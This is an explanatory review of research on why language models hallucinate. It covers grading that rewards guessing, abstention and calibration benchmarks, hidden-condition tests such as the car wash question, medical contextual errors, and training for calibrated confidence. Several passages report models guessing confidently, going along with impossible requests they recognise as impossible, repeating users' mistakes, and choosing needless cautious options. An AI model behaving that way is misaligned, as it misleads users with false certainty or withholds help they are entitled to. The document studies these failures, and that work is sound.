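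In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions that stated the scoring rule. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. On ordinary SimpleQA questions, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy. Grok 4's fell from 49% to 36%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop the safeguard. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. When there was no penalty, it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

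Stating the penalty did not eliminate overconfidence. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The experiment shows that a useful safeguard can lower accuracy scores. It doesn't show how often developers have rejected a safeguard for that reason, or what would happen if they trained models on the new scores.

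### How often current models abstain

In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstaining doesn't change it. The best models at launch scored only slightly above zero. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, yet Gemini 4 Carbon leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), with 54. Claude Opus 5.5 has 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46.

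The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a model with 90 right answers, 10 wrong ones and no abstentions would have a rate of 100%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%, and its sister model Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%. The numbers below combine the published figures to give a clearer comparison. They are per hundred questions, and the first row adds up to 101 because of rounding.

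| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the test, so it may be more useful to someone who can easily check its answers. It gives about 27 more answers per hundred questions than Gemini, which adds roughly 9 right answers and 17 wrong ones. Those extra answers are worth having only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The comparison is rough because the two models have also learned different facts.

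Newer models do not always abstain more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 72.6% on the earlier version of the test, up from 63.6% for Fable 5, while accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. Fable 5.1 gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones per hundred questions, so the score did not change. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 also answered more often when uncertain. Its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%, although its overall score improved.

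### What post-training does to confidence

Guessing would do less harm if a model's probabilities still showed how likely its answers were to be right. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models are often well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy, but post-training can make calibration worse. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less closely afterwards.

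Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. If the model puts probability *q* on A, its average pretraining penalty is −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0.6. If the model is instead given one point for a right answer, its average reward is 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 1. Training on that reward alone pushes the model towards answering A every time. Fifty sampled replies would then all agree, although A still has a 40% chance of being wrong.

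Some loss of calibration is desirable in the theory. A model that abstains when it lacks the answer must write "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in its training text, which makes δ large. This departure from the training text helps the user, unlike false certainty about A.

Human raters narrow the replies further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe a *typicality bias*, a tendency to prefer familiar text even when it is no better. To measure it, they took replies that people had rated separately for correctness and helpfulness, and formed 6,874 pairs with the same prompt and equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to find a reply more helpful if a pretrained model gave it a higher probability. The estimated weight of this preference, α, was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

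*Verbalized Sampling* also derives what happens when a developer trains a model on such ratings. Write π<sub>ref</sub> for the pretrained model's probabilities and *r*<sub>true</sub> for the part of the rating that reflects real quality. The number β sets how strongly training holds the new model close to the old one. The best reply probabilities are then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

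When raters see no difference in quality between replies, only the power γ affects the result, which is the power distribution from the Australian example. With γ = 2, raters who don't know the capital of Australia would favour "Sydney." as squaring did. If the raters know the capital, and their ratings multiply the weight of each Canberra reply by 5, Canberra's total rises from 60% to 86%. Typicality bias therefore does the most harm where raters can't judge the answer. The measured values of α don't give γ directly, because the researchers measured typicality per token and the formula uses whole replies.

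The narrowing can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when researchers asked models to choose among options with equal probability, more than 94% of requests produced the same option. For some options, the gap in raw scores exceeded 14, which makes the higher-scoring option over a million times as likely as the other. At a temperature of 2, it would still be about 1,100 times as likely.

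Replies to factual questions can also become less varied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. After post-training on human preferences, all the sampled replies had the same meaning for 40 to 79% of the questions. If that meaning is wrong, the model will tend to repeat the error when asked again. But training does not always narrow replies this way. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give replies that are too varied, depending on the data, and that the training stage at which variety shrinks differs between model families.

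As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model for several replies with a probability for each, such as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". In creative writing, this made the replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, and they report no loss of factual accuracy on other tasks.

### Where a program can check the answer

Guessing does much less harm when a program can discard the wrong guesses. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing a correct proof in one attempt. In 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or 99.3%. A proof checker, software that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, can then find it. Without a checker, the user must find the roughly five correct proofs among the 500 attempts.

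Developers can also use the checker in training by setting α to zero in the formula above and giving a reward of 1 to replies that pass and 0 to those that fail. This multiplies each passing reply's probability by *e*<sup>1/β</sup> before rescaling. With β = 0.2, that factor is 148, enough to raise the probability of a right answer from 1% to 60%. Replies with familiar wording get no reward unless the answer passes. In 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of statements that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the systems could not have copied the proofs from existing text.

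A checker verifies only what it tests, so software can pass its tests and still fail on an input they don't cover, and a valid proof can prove the wrong statement. Some tests use a second language model as the grader, and Kalai and colleagues warn that it may accept a wrong answer. A pass-or-fail reward also gives no credit for abstaining, so it doesn't teach a model when to admit doubt on questions that have no checker.

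No program can tell AI developers whether most advice is correct, such as advice about a foundation for a particular site or a contract for a particular client, and the outcome may take years to appear. Developers therefore use other measures of success. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, the Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein calls the models "plausibility engines" and says their makers optimise for goals including speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that people prefer replies that agree with them, so training on their ratings can reward a model for repeating a user's mistake.

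### Objections to the theory

Some researchers hold that hallucination is inevitable, whatever the incentives. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that such limits guarantee some hallucinations and that grading adds more. Kalai and colleagues reply that a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. Their claim and Xu's can both be true, because a system that says "I don't know" fails to give the right answer without giving a wrong one. But a system that avoids every error may answer very few questions.

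A language model must always produce a next token, but it can still withhold an answer, because "I don't know" also consists of tokens. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that the model cannot withhold an answer, so incentives can change only its style. Yet the two OpenAI models gave such replies at very different rates, 52% for the newer model and 1% for o4-mini. The newer model's abstentions also didn't look random. If it had abstained on a random half of the questions it could answer, its accuracy should have been far below o4-mini's, but it was only two points lower. The models differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive, but the result is hard to explain if only style had changed.

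*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of invented references but don't separate them by experiment. A model may invent a reference because it can't recall a real one, or because training rewarded it for producing something. The paper proposes comparing questions about obscure but real works with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to find the answer in both cases, but the honest reply differs. Better search would help with missing knowledge, but under right-or-wrong grading, guessing would still raise the model's expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

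The theory also leaves out errors that depend on facts missing from the prompt, such as the flood plain. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. A penalty for errors can't discourage this reply unless the grader knows which kind of phone the user meant.

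## What happens when one detail changes the right answer?

The user who asked about phones left out the fact that decided the answer, but a question that spread on social media in February 2026 included everything a person would need. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the man who posted the question on the social network Mastodon had tried it on ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity, and that all four recommended walking. Readers of the technology forum Hacker News compared the mistake to the *frame problem*, an old name in AI research for the difficulty of working out which unstated facts matter.

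*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) asked 53 models the question ten times each. The models had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason.

| Answers over ten attempts | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Always "drive" | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| Sometimes "drive" | 15 | GPT-5 (7 of 10), Kimi K2.5 (5 of 10) |
| Never "drive" | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, every Llama and Mistral model |

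So 33 of the models consistently gave the wrong answer, "walk." They usually explained that walking such a short distance saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but still chose walking. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" in an earlier single trial, arguing that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving. In the ten repeats, it gave the same argument but chose "walk" every time.

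Wunderlich also had a survey company put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". Seven models did better, and GPT-5 did about as well, at 70%. The comparison is loose because the human figure is a share of people who each answered once, probably in a hurry, while GPT-5's is a share of one model's attempts. The survey does show that the question is easy to get wrong if you answer quickly.

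### A short distance against an unstated condition

People usually walk short distances, and that rule gives the right answer for buying a coffee, mailing a letter or picking up a loaf of bread. But a trip to the car wash has an unstated condition, that the car must be there, which should override the distance completely.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured this competition in seven open models. They didn't let the models write anything. They compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the model's immediate answer:

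$$s = \ln p(\text{walk}) - \ln p(\text{drive})$$

A positive score favours walking. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same with a question about going for coffee, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If the condition settled the matter, the car wash score would be below zero at every distance. In all seven models it instead fell as the distance grew, along much the same curve as the coffee score, with a roughly constant shift towards driving. Converted into odds, some of the scores look like this:

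| Model | Coffee shop 10 m away | Car wash 10 m away | Shortest tested distance at which the model favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4,400 to 1 for walking | 130 to 1 for walking | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100 to 1 for walking | 15 to 1 for walking | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 to 1 for walking | 8 to 1 for driving | 10 m |

The need to bring the car cut the odds of Qwen3-32B recommending walking by a factor of about 33, but its preference for walking was so strong that it still favoured it. GPT-OSS-120B got the question right mainly because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. Its success was fragile, as it said "drive" only once in ten attempts when it wrote out its answers in Wunderlich's test.

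These scores show how the model's answer depends on the distance, but not what computation inside the model produces that answer. They also measure only the model's preference before it writes any reasoning.

### Five kinds of hidden condition

To find out how common the problem is, Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 everyday prompts and gave each one to 14 models ten times. In 142 of the prompts, a tempting cue such as a short distance or a low price points to one option, but a hidden condition rules that option out. Another 141 are rewrites of these without the condition. The rest vary how strong the cue is or how much the wording helps, or contain no conflict. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on about 90% of a sample of 300.

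| Hidden condition | Example | Average accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Presence*: something must be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% | 29.4–91.1% |
| *Procedural*: a step or a time window | The shop is closed | 81.7% | 72.9–90.0% |
| *Scope*: the service must be on offer | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% | 73.9–92.6% |
| *Capability*: the means must be able to do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% | 70.0–100% |
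| *Validity*: a precondition must hold | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% | 84.1–96.9% |

Presence prompts were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 got 60.6% of them right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 60.0%, although both did far better on most other kinds. Average accuracy also rose as the cue got weaker. Across 19 scenarios with three versions each, it was 70.0% with a strong cue, 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. In the car wash scenario, the strong cue was a distance of 50 metres, the medium one was a ten-minute walk and the weak one was two miles.

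Across all five kinds, the models chose correctly 84.2% of the time on prompts that the researchers had designed to mislead them. Even on these prompts, a user who stopped taking practical advice from chatbots after reading about the car wash would reject about five right answers for every wrong one.

### Right answers that come from caution

A model can answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed, or because it tends to choose the more careful option whenever a question looks like a trick. To find out which, a tester has to change the question so that the car isn't needed. For example, if the user is only going to the car wash to buy a gift card, walking is the right answer.

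On the 141 rewrites, accuracy fell for 11 of the 14 models, and average accuracy was 73.9%. This suggests that some of the correct answers reflected a habit of caution, but Li, Zhang and colleagues do not think this set of prompts can prove it. The two versions of a scenario differed in length by ten words on average, so something other than the condition might have changed the answer. Human graders also agreed with the automatic grader less often on the rewrites.

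So they built 100 closely matched pairs. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for example, turns an object that is too heavy to carry into one that a person can carry, and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action in both versions. They then tested ten models in July 2026 and calculated a score called *selectivity*:

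$$S = p_A - p_R$$

Here $p_A$ is how often the model chooses the careful option when the condition applies, and $p_R$ is how often it chooses that option once the condition no longer applies. A model that always chooses the careful option scores zero.

| | Careful option when needed | Careful option when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
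| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Always careful (hypothetical) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

All ten models chose the careful option when it wasn't needed more often than they missed a real condition. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, so it would get a perfect score on a test made up only of trick questions. But in 19 pairs, it mostly chose the careful option in both versions. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to select the pairs.

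The matched pairs support the suspicion about caution, but they also confirm the original failure. The models chose correctly 73% of the time when something had to be present, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of condition. In one scenario, the models had to choose between walking and driving across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and they chose driving only 46% of the time.

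Written reasoning seems to help. In Wunderlich's test, Grok 4.1 answered "drive" eight times out of ten with reasoning on and never with it off. But the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 got only 57.8% of the presence prompts right in the 500-prompt set. Prompts that make a model reason in set steps can also help. However, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that one such prompt worked every time on its own but at most 30% of the time inside a long commercial prompt.

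### Famous puzzles with a changed detail

The usual rule in the car wash question comes from many ordinary errands, but a single famous puzzle can also pull a model towards a familiar answer. *Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) took 25 well-known puzzles and altered them to make 149 versions with different answers. In one riddle, a man calls his dog from across a river, and the dog reaches him without using the bridge or getting wet. The familiar solution is that the river is frozen. The altered version takes place on a hot day in heavy rain, which rules out ice.

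The models dated from October 2024 to May 2025. The leading models solved nearly all of the original puzzles but far fewer of the altered ones. OpenAI's o3 did best on the altered puzzles, solving 89 of 149 (59.7%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 87 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 81. GPT-4o solved 44. A common mistake, which the researchers call *phantom recall*, was to confidently repeat the well-known solution.

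Models that reason before answering did better here as well. o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash was smaller, at 33 to 18. Each comparison is between two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

Some of the altered puzzles also have debatable answers. The researchers rewrote 43 of the more open-ended ones to narrow the possible answers. The rewritten dog riddle offers a choice between a frozen river and a bald dog, but a sensible person might not think of a bald dog unprompted. Some defensible answers may therefore have been marked wrong in the open-ended versions.

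These models are now old, and their scores provide little evidence about current ones. The 2026 tests with fresh numbers in mathematics problems gave a better picture of recent models, but they were easier in one respect, because the familiar method still works when only the numbers change. In the riddle, the hot day makes the familiar solution wrong.

### Added text that should not matter

Models can also change their answers when the added text is irrelevant to the question. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of exam questions. For most models, accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others, leaving an almost unchanged average that would normally count as a sign of robustness.

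Suppose a model gets one question right 80% of the time and another 30% of the time. After someone adds the nonsense, the two figures swap. Average accuracy is still 55%, although the model's accuracy on each question has changed by 50 points. To catch this, the researchers ignored the direction of each change. If Δ<sub>i</sub> is the change in accuracy on question *i*, and there are *N* questions, then

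$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

They also measured the average drop on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Sampling alone would put both measures above zero, so the researchers estimated how large each would be by chance and subtracted that amount. The table gives results in percentage points for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam collection, with reasoning switched off.

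| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Drop on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Even ten tokens of nonsense had some effect on the models' answers. Real web pages and earlier, unrelated questions in the same conversation had similar effects, so the problem isn't limited to strange input. The affected questions differed from model to model. Answers tended to change more when a model was already unsure, but its uncertainty did not predict whether the change would make the answer better or worse.

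Reasoning reduced the problem but did not remove it. A low reasoning setting sharply cut GPT-5.4's instability, but raising the setting from medium to high did not reduce the drop on the worst tenth. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its drop on the worst tenth from 19.7 points to 6.4.

In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) searched for added sentences that sound natural and leave the right answer unchanged, yet push a model towards a particular wrong option. They found such sentences for most of the decisions that each of four systems had originally got right. This shows that ordinary-looking text can flip an answer, but not how often that happens by accident, because they were looking for the worst cases and several of the systems were small.

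When a user tests a chatbot by adding a fact and asking again, a changed answer may mean that the fact was important. But an irrelevant detail might also have changed the answer.

### Contextual errors in medicine

Doctors routinely deal with details that change the right answer. In *One Patient, Many Contexts*, Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) call outputs *contextual errors* when they seem plausible but miss critical information about the patient or the situation. *Nature Medicine* published the article in February 2026 as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*. Its cases illustrate an argument about how developers should build medical AI and are not measurements.

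In one case, a patient with a rare disease has symptoms in both the nervous system and the lungs, and sees a neurologist and a lung specialist. Each considers the likely causes in their own field, and neither looks for a single disease that would explain both sets of symptoms. An AI system trained on records divided by specialty could make the same mistake.

Where a patient lives can also change the right answer. The World Health Organization recommends a preventive tuberculosis drug for people with HIV in areas where tuberculosis is common, but doctors disagree about when to start it, partly because the risk varies by region. If two patients have the same test results but one lives near a clinic and the other can't easily return for a check-up, it may be safer to admit the second patient to hospital.

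In the last case, the right answer depends on a patient's circumstances. Someone arrives at an emergency department with severe symptoms, having never followed up a referral to a cancer specialist. The obvious advice, to remind the patient to make the appointment, won't solve the problem if the patient lives far from the clinic, lacks transport or childcare, or can't take time off work. Li, Reis and colleagues suggest a chatbot that monitors the symptoms at home and reports to the medical team. That might help the team keep track of the patient, but it wouldn't get the patient to the specialist either.

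*LLM-assisted medical documentation* warns that a model might recommend a reasonable-sounding six-month check-up for a glaucoma patient who should come back in three months because they don't reliably follow their treatment. *Artificial intelligence in pathology* describes a model, PathChat, that handled such a detail correctly. The same pattern in a tissue sample can be harmless in one patient and cancerous in another. Given a note that the patient had received a transplant, PathChat gave more weight to a disorder that occurs after transplants than to ordinary lymphoma.

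A study in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026 tested how models handle incomplete information. Researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham gave 29 standard cases to 21 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, and revealed each case in stages. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But early in a case, when a doctor should list the conditions that could explain the symptoms so far (a *differential diagnosis*), the models failed to produce an appropriate list more than 80% of the time. The researchers say the models settled on a single answer too soon.

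That is a serious weakness if a patient describes two symptoms and leaves out a third. However, the researchers switched off web search and reasoning, which probably made the models look worse than they would in normal use. They also didn't change one detail at a time, so the study can't show how often a particular missing fact led to a wrong diagnosis.

Evidence from real clinics is more encouraging about context. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined nearly 1,500 AI responses in African primary care. About 99% agreed with local guidelines, and evaluators found only seven that didn't suit the patient's social or cultural situation or the clinic's resources. Potentially harmful recommendations were far more common, appearing in 115 responses (7.8%). Clinicians seemed to follow this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in another 42. A poor fit may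 be harder to spot, though. If nobody recorded that a patient couldn't travel, a reviewer would see nothing wrong with a referral to a distant hospital.

### Ignored, missed or never supplied

The wrong answers in these examples have three different causes, which call for different remedies.

| What happened to the detail | Example | Effect of stating it plainly |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt gave it and the model ignored it | The hot day in the dog riddle | Uncertain, since the prompt already stated it |
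| The prompt implied it and the model missed it | The car has to be at the car wash | Usually corrects the answer |
| Nobody supplied it | The patient has no transport | Lets the model take it into account for the first time |

The matched pairs are good evidence that the models mainly had trouble working out the implied condition, and could generally use it once it was stated. Li, Zhang and colleagues added a short clause stating the condition, for example that the couch was far too heavy to carry. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. A clause of similar length about the couch's colour made almost no difference. With the condition stated, all ten models were right at least 95% of the time.

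Stating the detail isn't always enough, because a model can mention a problem and carry on regardless. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 impossible requests, such as moving water with a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could prompt a calculation. GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem and declined in 27.1% of its replies. In another 44.0%, it showed it recognised the problem but went along with the request anyway. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 54.8% and 13.5%.

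The researchers then returned to the cases in which four of the models had gone along with an impossible request despite recognising the problem. When asked about the relevant fact without the task and its numbers, each model gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time, so the models had the knowledge but had failed to act on it. The overall failure rates are much higher than a user would see in practice, because the researchers kept requests that a model had already failed. Models can also ignore a stated detail in ordinary documents, such as a contract that gives a common word its own definition.

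Better reasoning can help with details that are stated or implied, but it can do only so much about facts that nobody supplied. Suppose the owners of all 100 building sites, 95 of which suit the standard foundation, type the same prompt. A model that must name one foundation is most accurate if it always gives the usual answer, which is right for 95 owners and wrong for the five on the flood plain. If it recommended the flood-resistant foundation one time in ten, its expected accuracy would fall from 95% to 86%, because most of those recommendations would go to owners who don't need it.

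To do better, the model has to find out whether the site floods, perhaps by checking a flood map, or give a conditional answer, such as that the standard foundation is suitable unless the site floods. Li, Reis and colleagues propose that medical models identify missing information and ask the user for it. The owner could answer a question about flooding in a few seconds, but only if the model recognises that flooding matters and asks before it answers.

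## Can models be trained to hold back or ask for context?

A model without information about whether a building site floods can still respond honestly by stating how confident it is in the standard foundation, declining to answer, or asking about flooding. Researchers have trained small models to do each of these by changing which responses earn a reward. The drawbacks include longer replies, withheld correct answers, and unnecessary questions for some users.

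### Stating an honest confidence

Right-or-wrong grading gives a lucky guess the same point as an answer the model was sure of. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer, and subtracted a penalty for miscalibration:

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

Here *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected penalty is

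$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p$$
$$= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't contain *q*, so the model can only reduce the squared term, which is zero when *q* = *p*. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 at a stated confidence of 0.7, 0.25 at 0.5, and 0.30 at 1.

With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The point for a right answer removes that incentive. If a model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right, *p*, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining wouldn't work here, because with a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is lower than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. *On the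 effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) argues that two confidence rewards proposed in 2026 can be highest at a confidence that doesn't match the chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both paragraphs. After ordinary training, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.37. With the new reward, the gap was 0.03, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training). On six other test sets, which covered unfamiliar material, the gap was smaller than after ordinary training (0.46) but still 0.21.

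Even on the familiar questions, the confidence was only moderately useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Replies also grew from 92 tokens to 249, because the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. Without the analysis, replies were 113 tokens long and the gap rose to 0.09. Another version was trained first on 500 examples of such analysis written by a stronger model, then on mathematics. It was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training.

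Another limit is that a model can learn only from the confidence values it happens to write during training, according to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with this reward stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, although the prompt allowed finer values.

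### Abstaining below a chosen confidence

Once a model states its confidence, software can withhold every answer below a threshold. Kalai and colleagues use the term *behavioural calibration* for answering only above a chosen confidence. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics with the squared-error reward and tested it on 100 very hard problems. With the threshold at 50%, it either gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 39% after ordinary training. In the other 22% of cases, it either gave a wrong answer or withheld a right one, so the threshold withheld at most 22 right answers per hundred problems. When it answered everything, the model solved about 40 per hundred, slightly more than after ordinary training.

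GPT-5 scored 72% on the same measure. But it could solve 68% of the problems, so it would still be the more useful model for most purposes.

The skill partly carried over to a subject the model hadn't been trained on. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 56% to 70%. But the small model answered only about 6% of the questions correctly, and its confidence was still far too high.

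A more direct method is to put the target in the prompt and train with the penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for wrong answers. When Wu, Liu et al. tried this, the model abstained about equally often whatever the target, and too often when the target was zero. He et al. traced the failure to a step in the usual training method. The model writes several replies to each question, and each reply's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of four replies abstain and two are wrong. The rewards are 0, 0, −1 and −1 with a penalty of 1, and 0, 0, −9 and −9 with a penalty of 9. In both cases the scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the model can't learn that errors matter more in the second case.

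He and colleagues left out the division. They also scaled the rewards down at high targets as training went on, so the largest penalties didn't outweigh everything else. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then responded to the target. The figures below are per hundred questions and approximate, because they combine averages over eight test sets.

| Target in the prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
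|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 26 | 19 |
| 90% | 41 | 10 | 49 |

Raising the target prevented about 16 errors but also about 14 right answers. That is well worth it for a user who needs 90% reliability, because that target implies that an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. A user who weighs the two equally gains almost nothing.

The model also missed the higher target, because only 81% of the answers it gave were right. On SimpleQA, it fell short of its targets by 38 points on average, about the same as a model with ordinary training, although it answered fewer questions. Abstention works best when a model can solve some of the problems and can roughly identify which ones. A model that would get almost every question wrong has few correct answers to select.

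### A true answer that says less

Someone who doesn't know a specific answer can often give a true but less specific one instead of guessing or saying nothing. For example, a person who can't remember that the cyclist Allan Peiper was born in Victoria can still say that he was born in Australia. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) tested whether models do this in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*. (The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers should be as informative as required but assert only what they know.) They replaced real people, companies and products with invented names of a similar kind, then compared the probabilities that models assigned to wrong specific completions and to correct general ones, such as "a region in his country".

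The smaller models preferred the general completions, but the larger ones preferred the incorrect, specific ones. The larger models did have information that could have helped, since a simple classifier could usually tell real names from invented ones using their internal activity. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned the patterns of web text, which tends to name particular places because it is written to inform.

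The experiment used Pythia models, which are several years old and have only been pretrained, so it doesn't show what current chatbots do. The general phrases were also oddly worded. Hardly anyone writes that a cyclist "was born in a region in his country", so some of the preference may reflect the wording rather than the answer.

Srinivas and colleagues propose training or steering models to give less specific answers when the internal signal indicates an unknown name, but they haven't tested this. Grading would probably have to change too, because a test where the correct answer is "Victoria" may give no credit for "Australia". Suppose a right specific answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and a true general one earned 0.4. A model with a 50% chance of naming the right state would average 0 points by naming one and 0.4 by saying "Australia". It should name a state only if its chance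 of being right is above 70%.

### Asking for the missing fact

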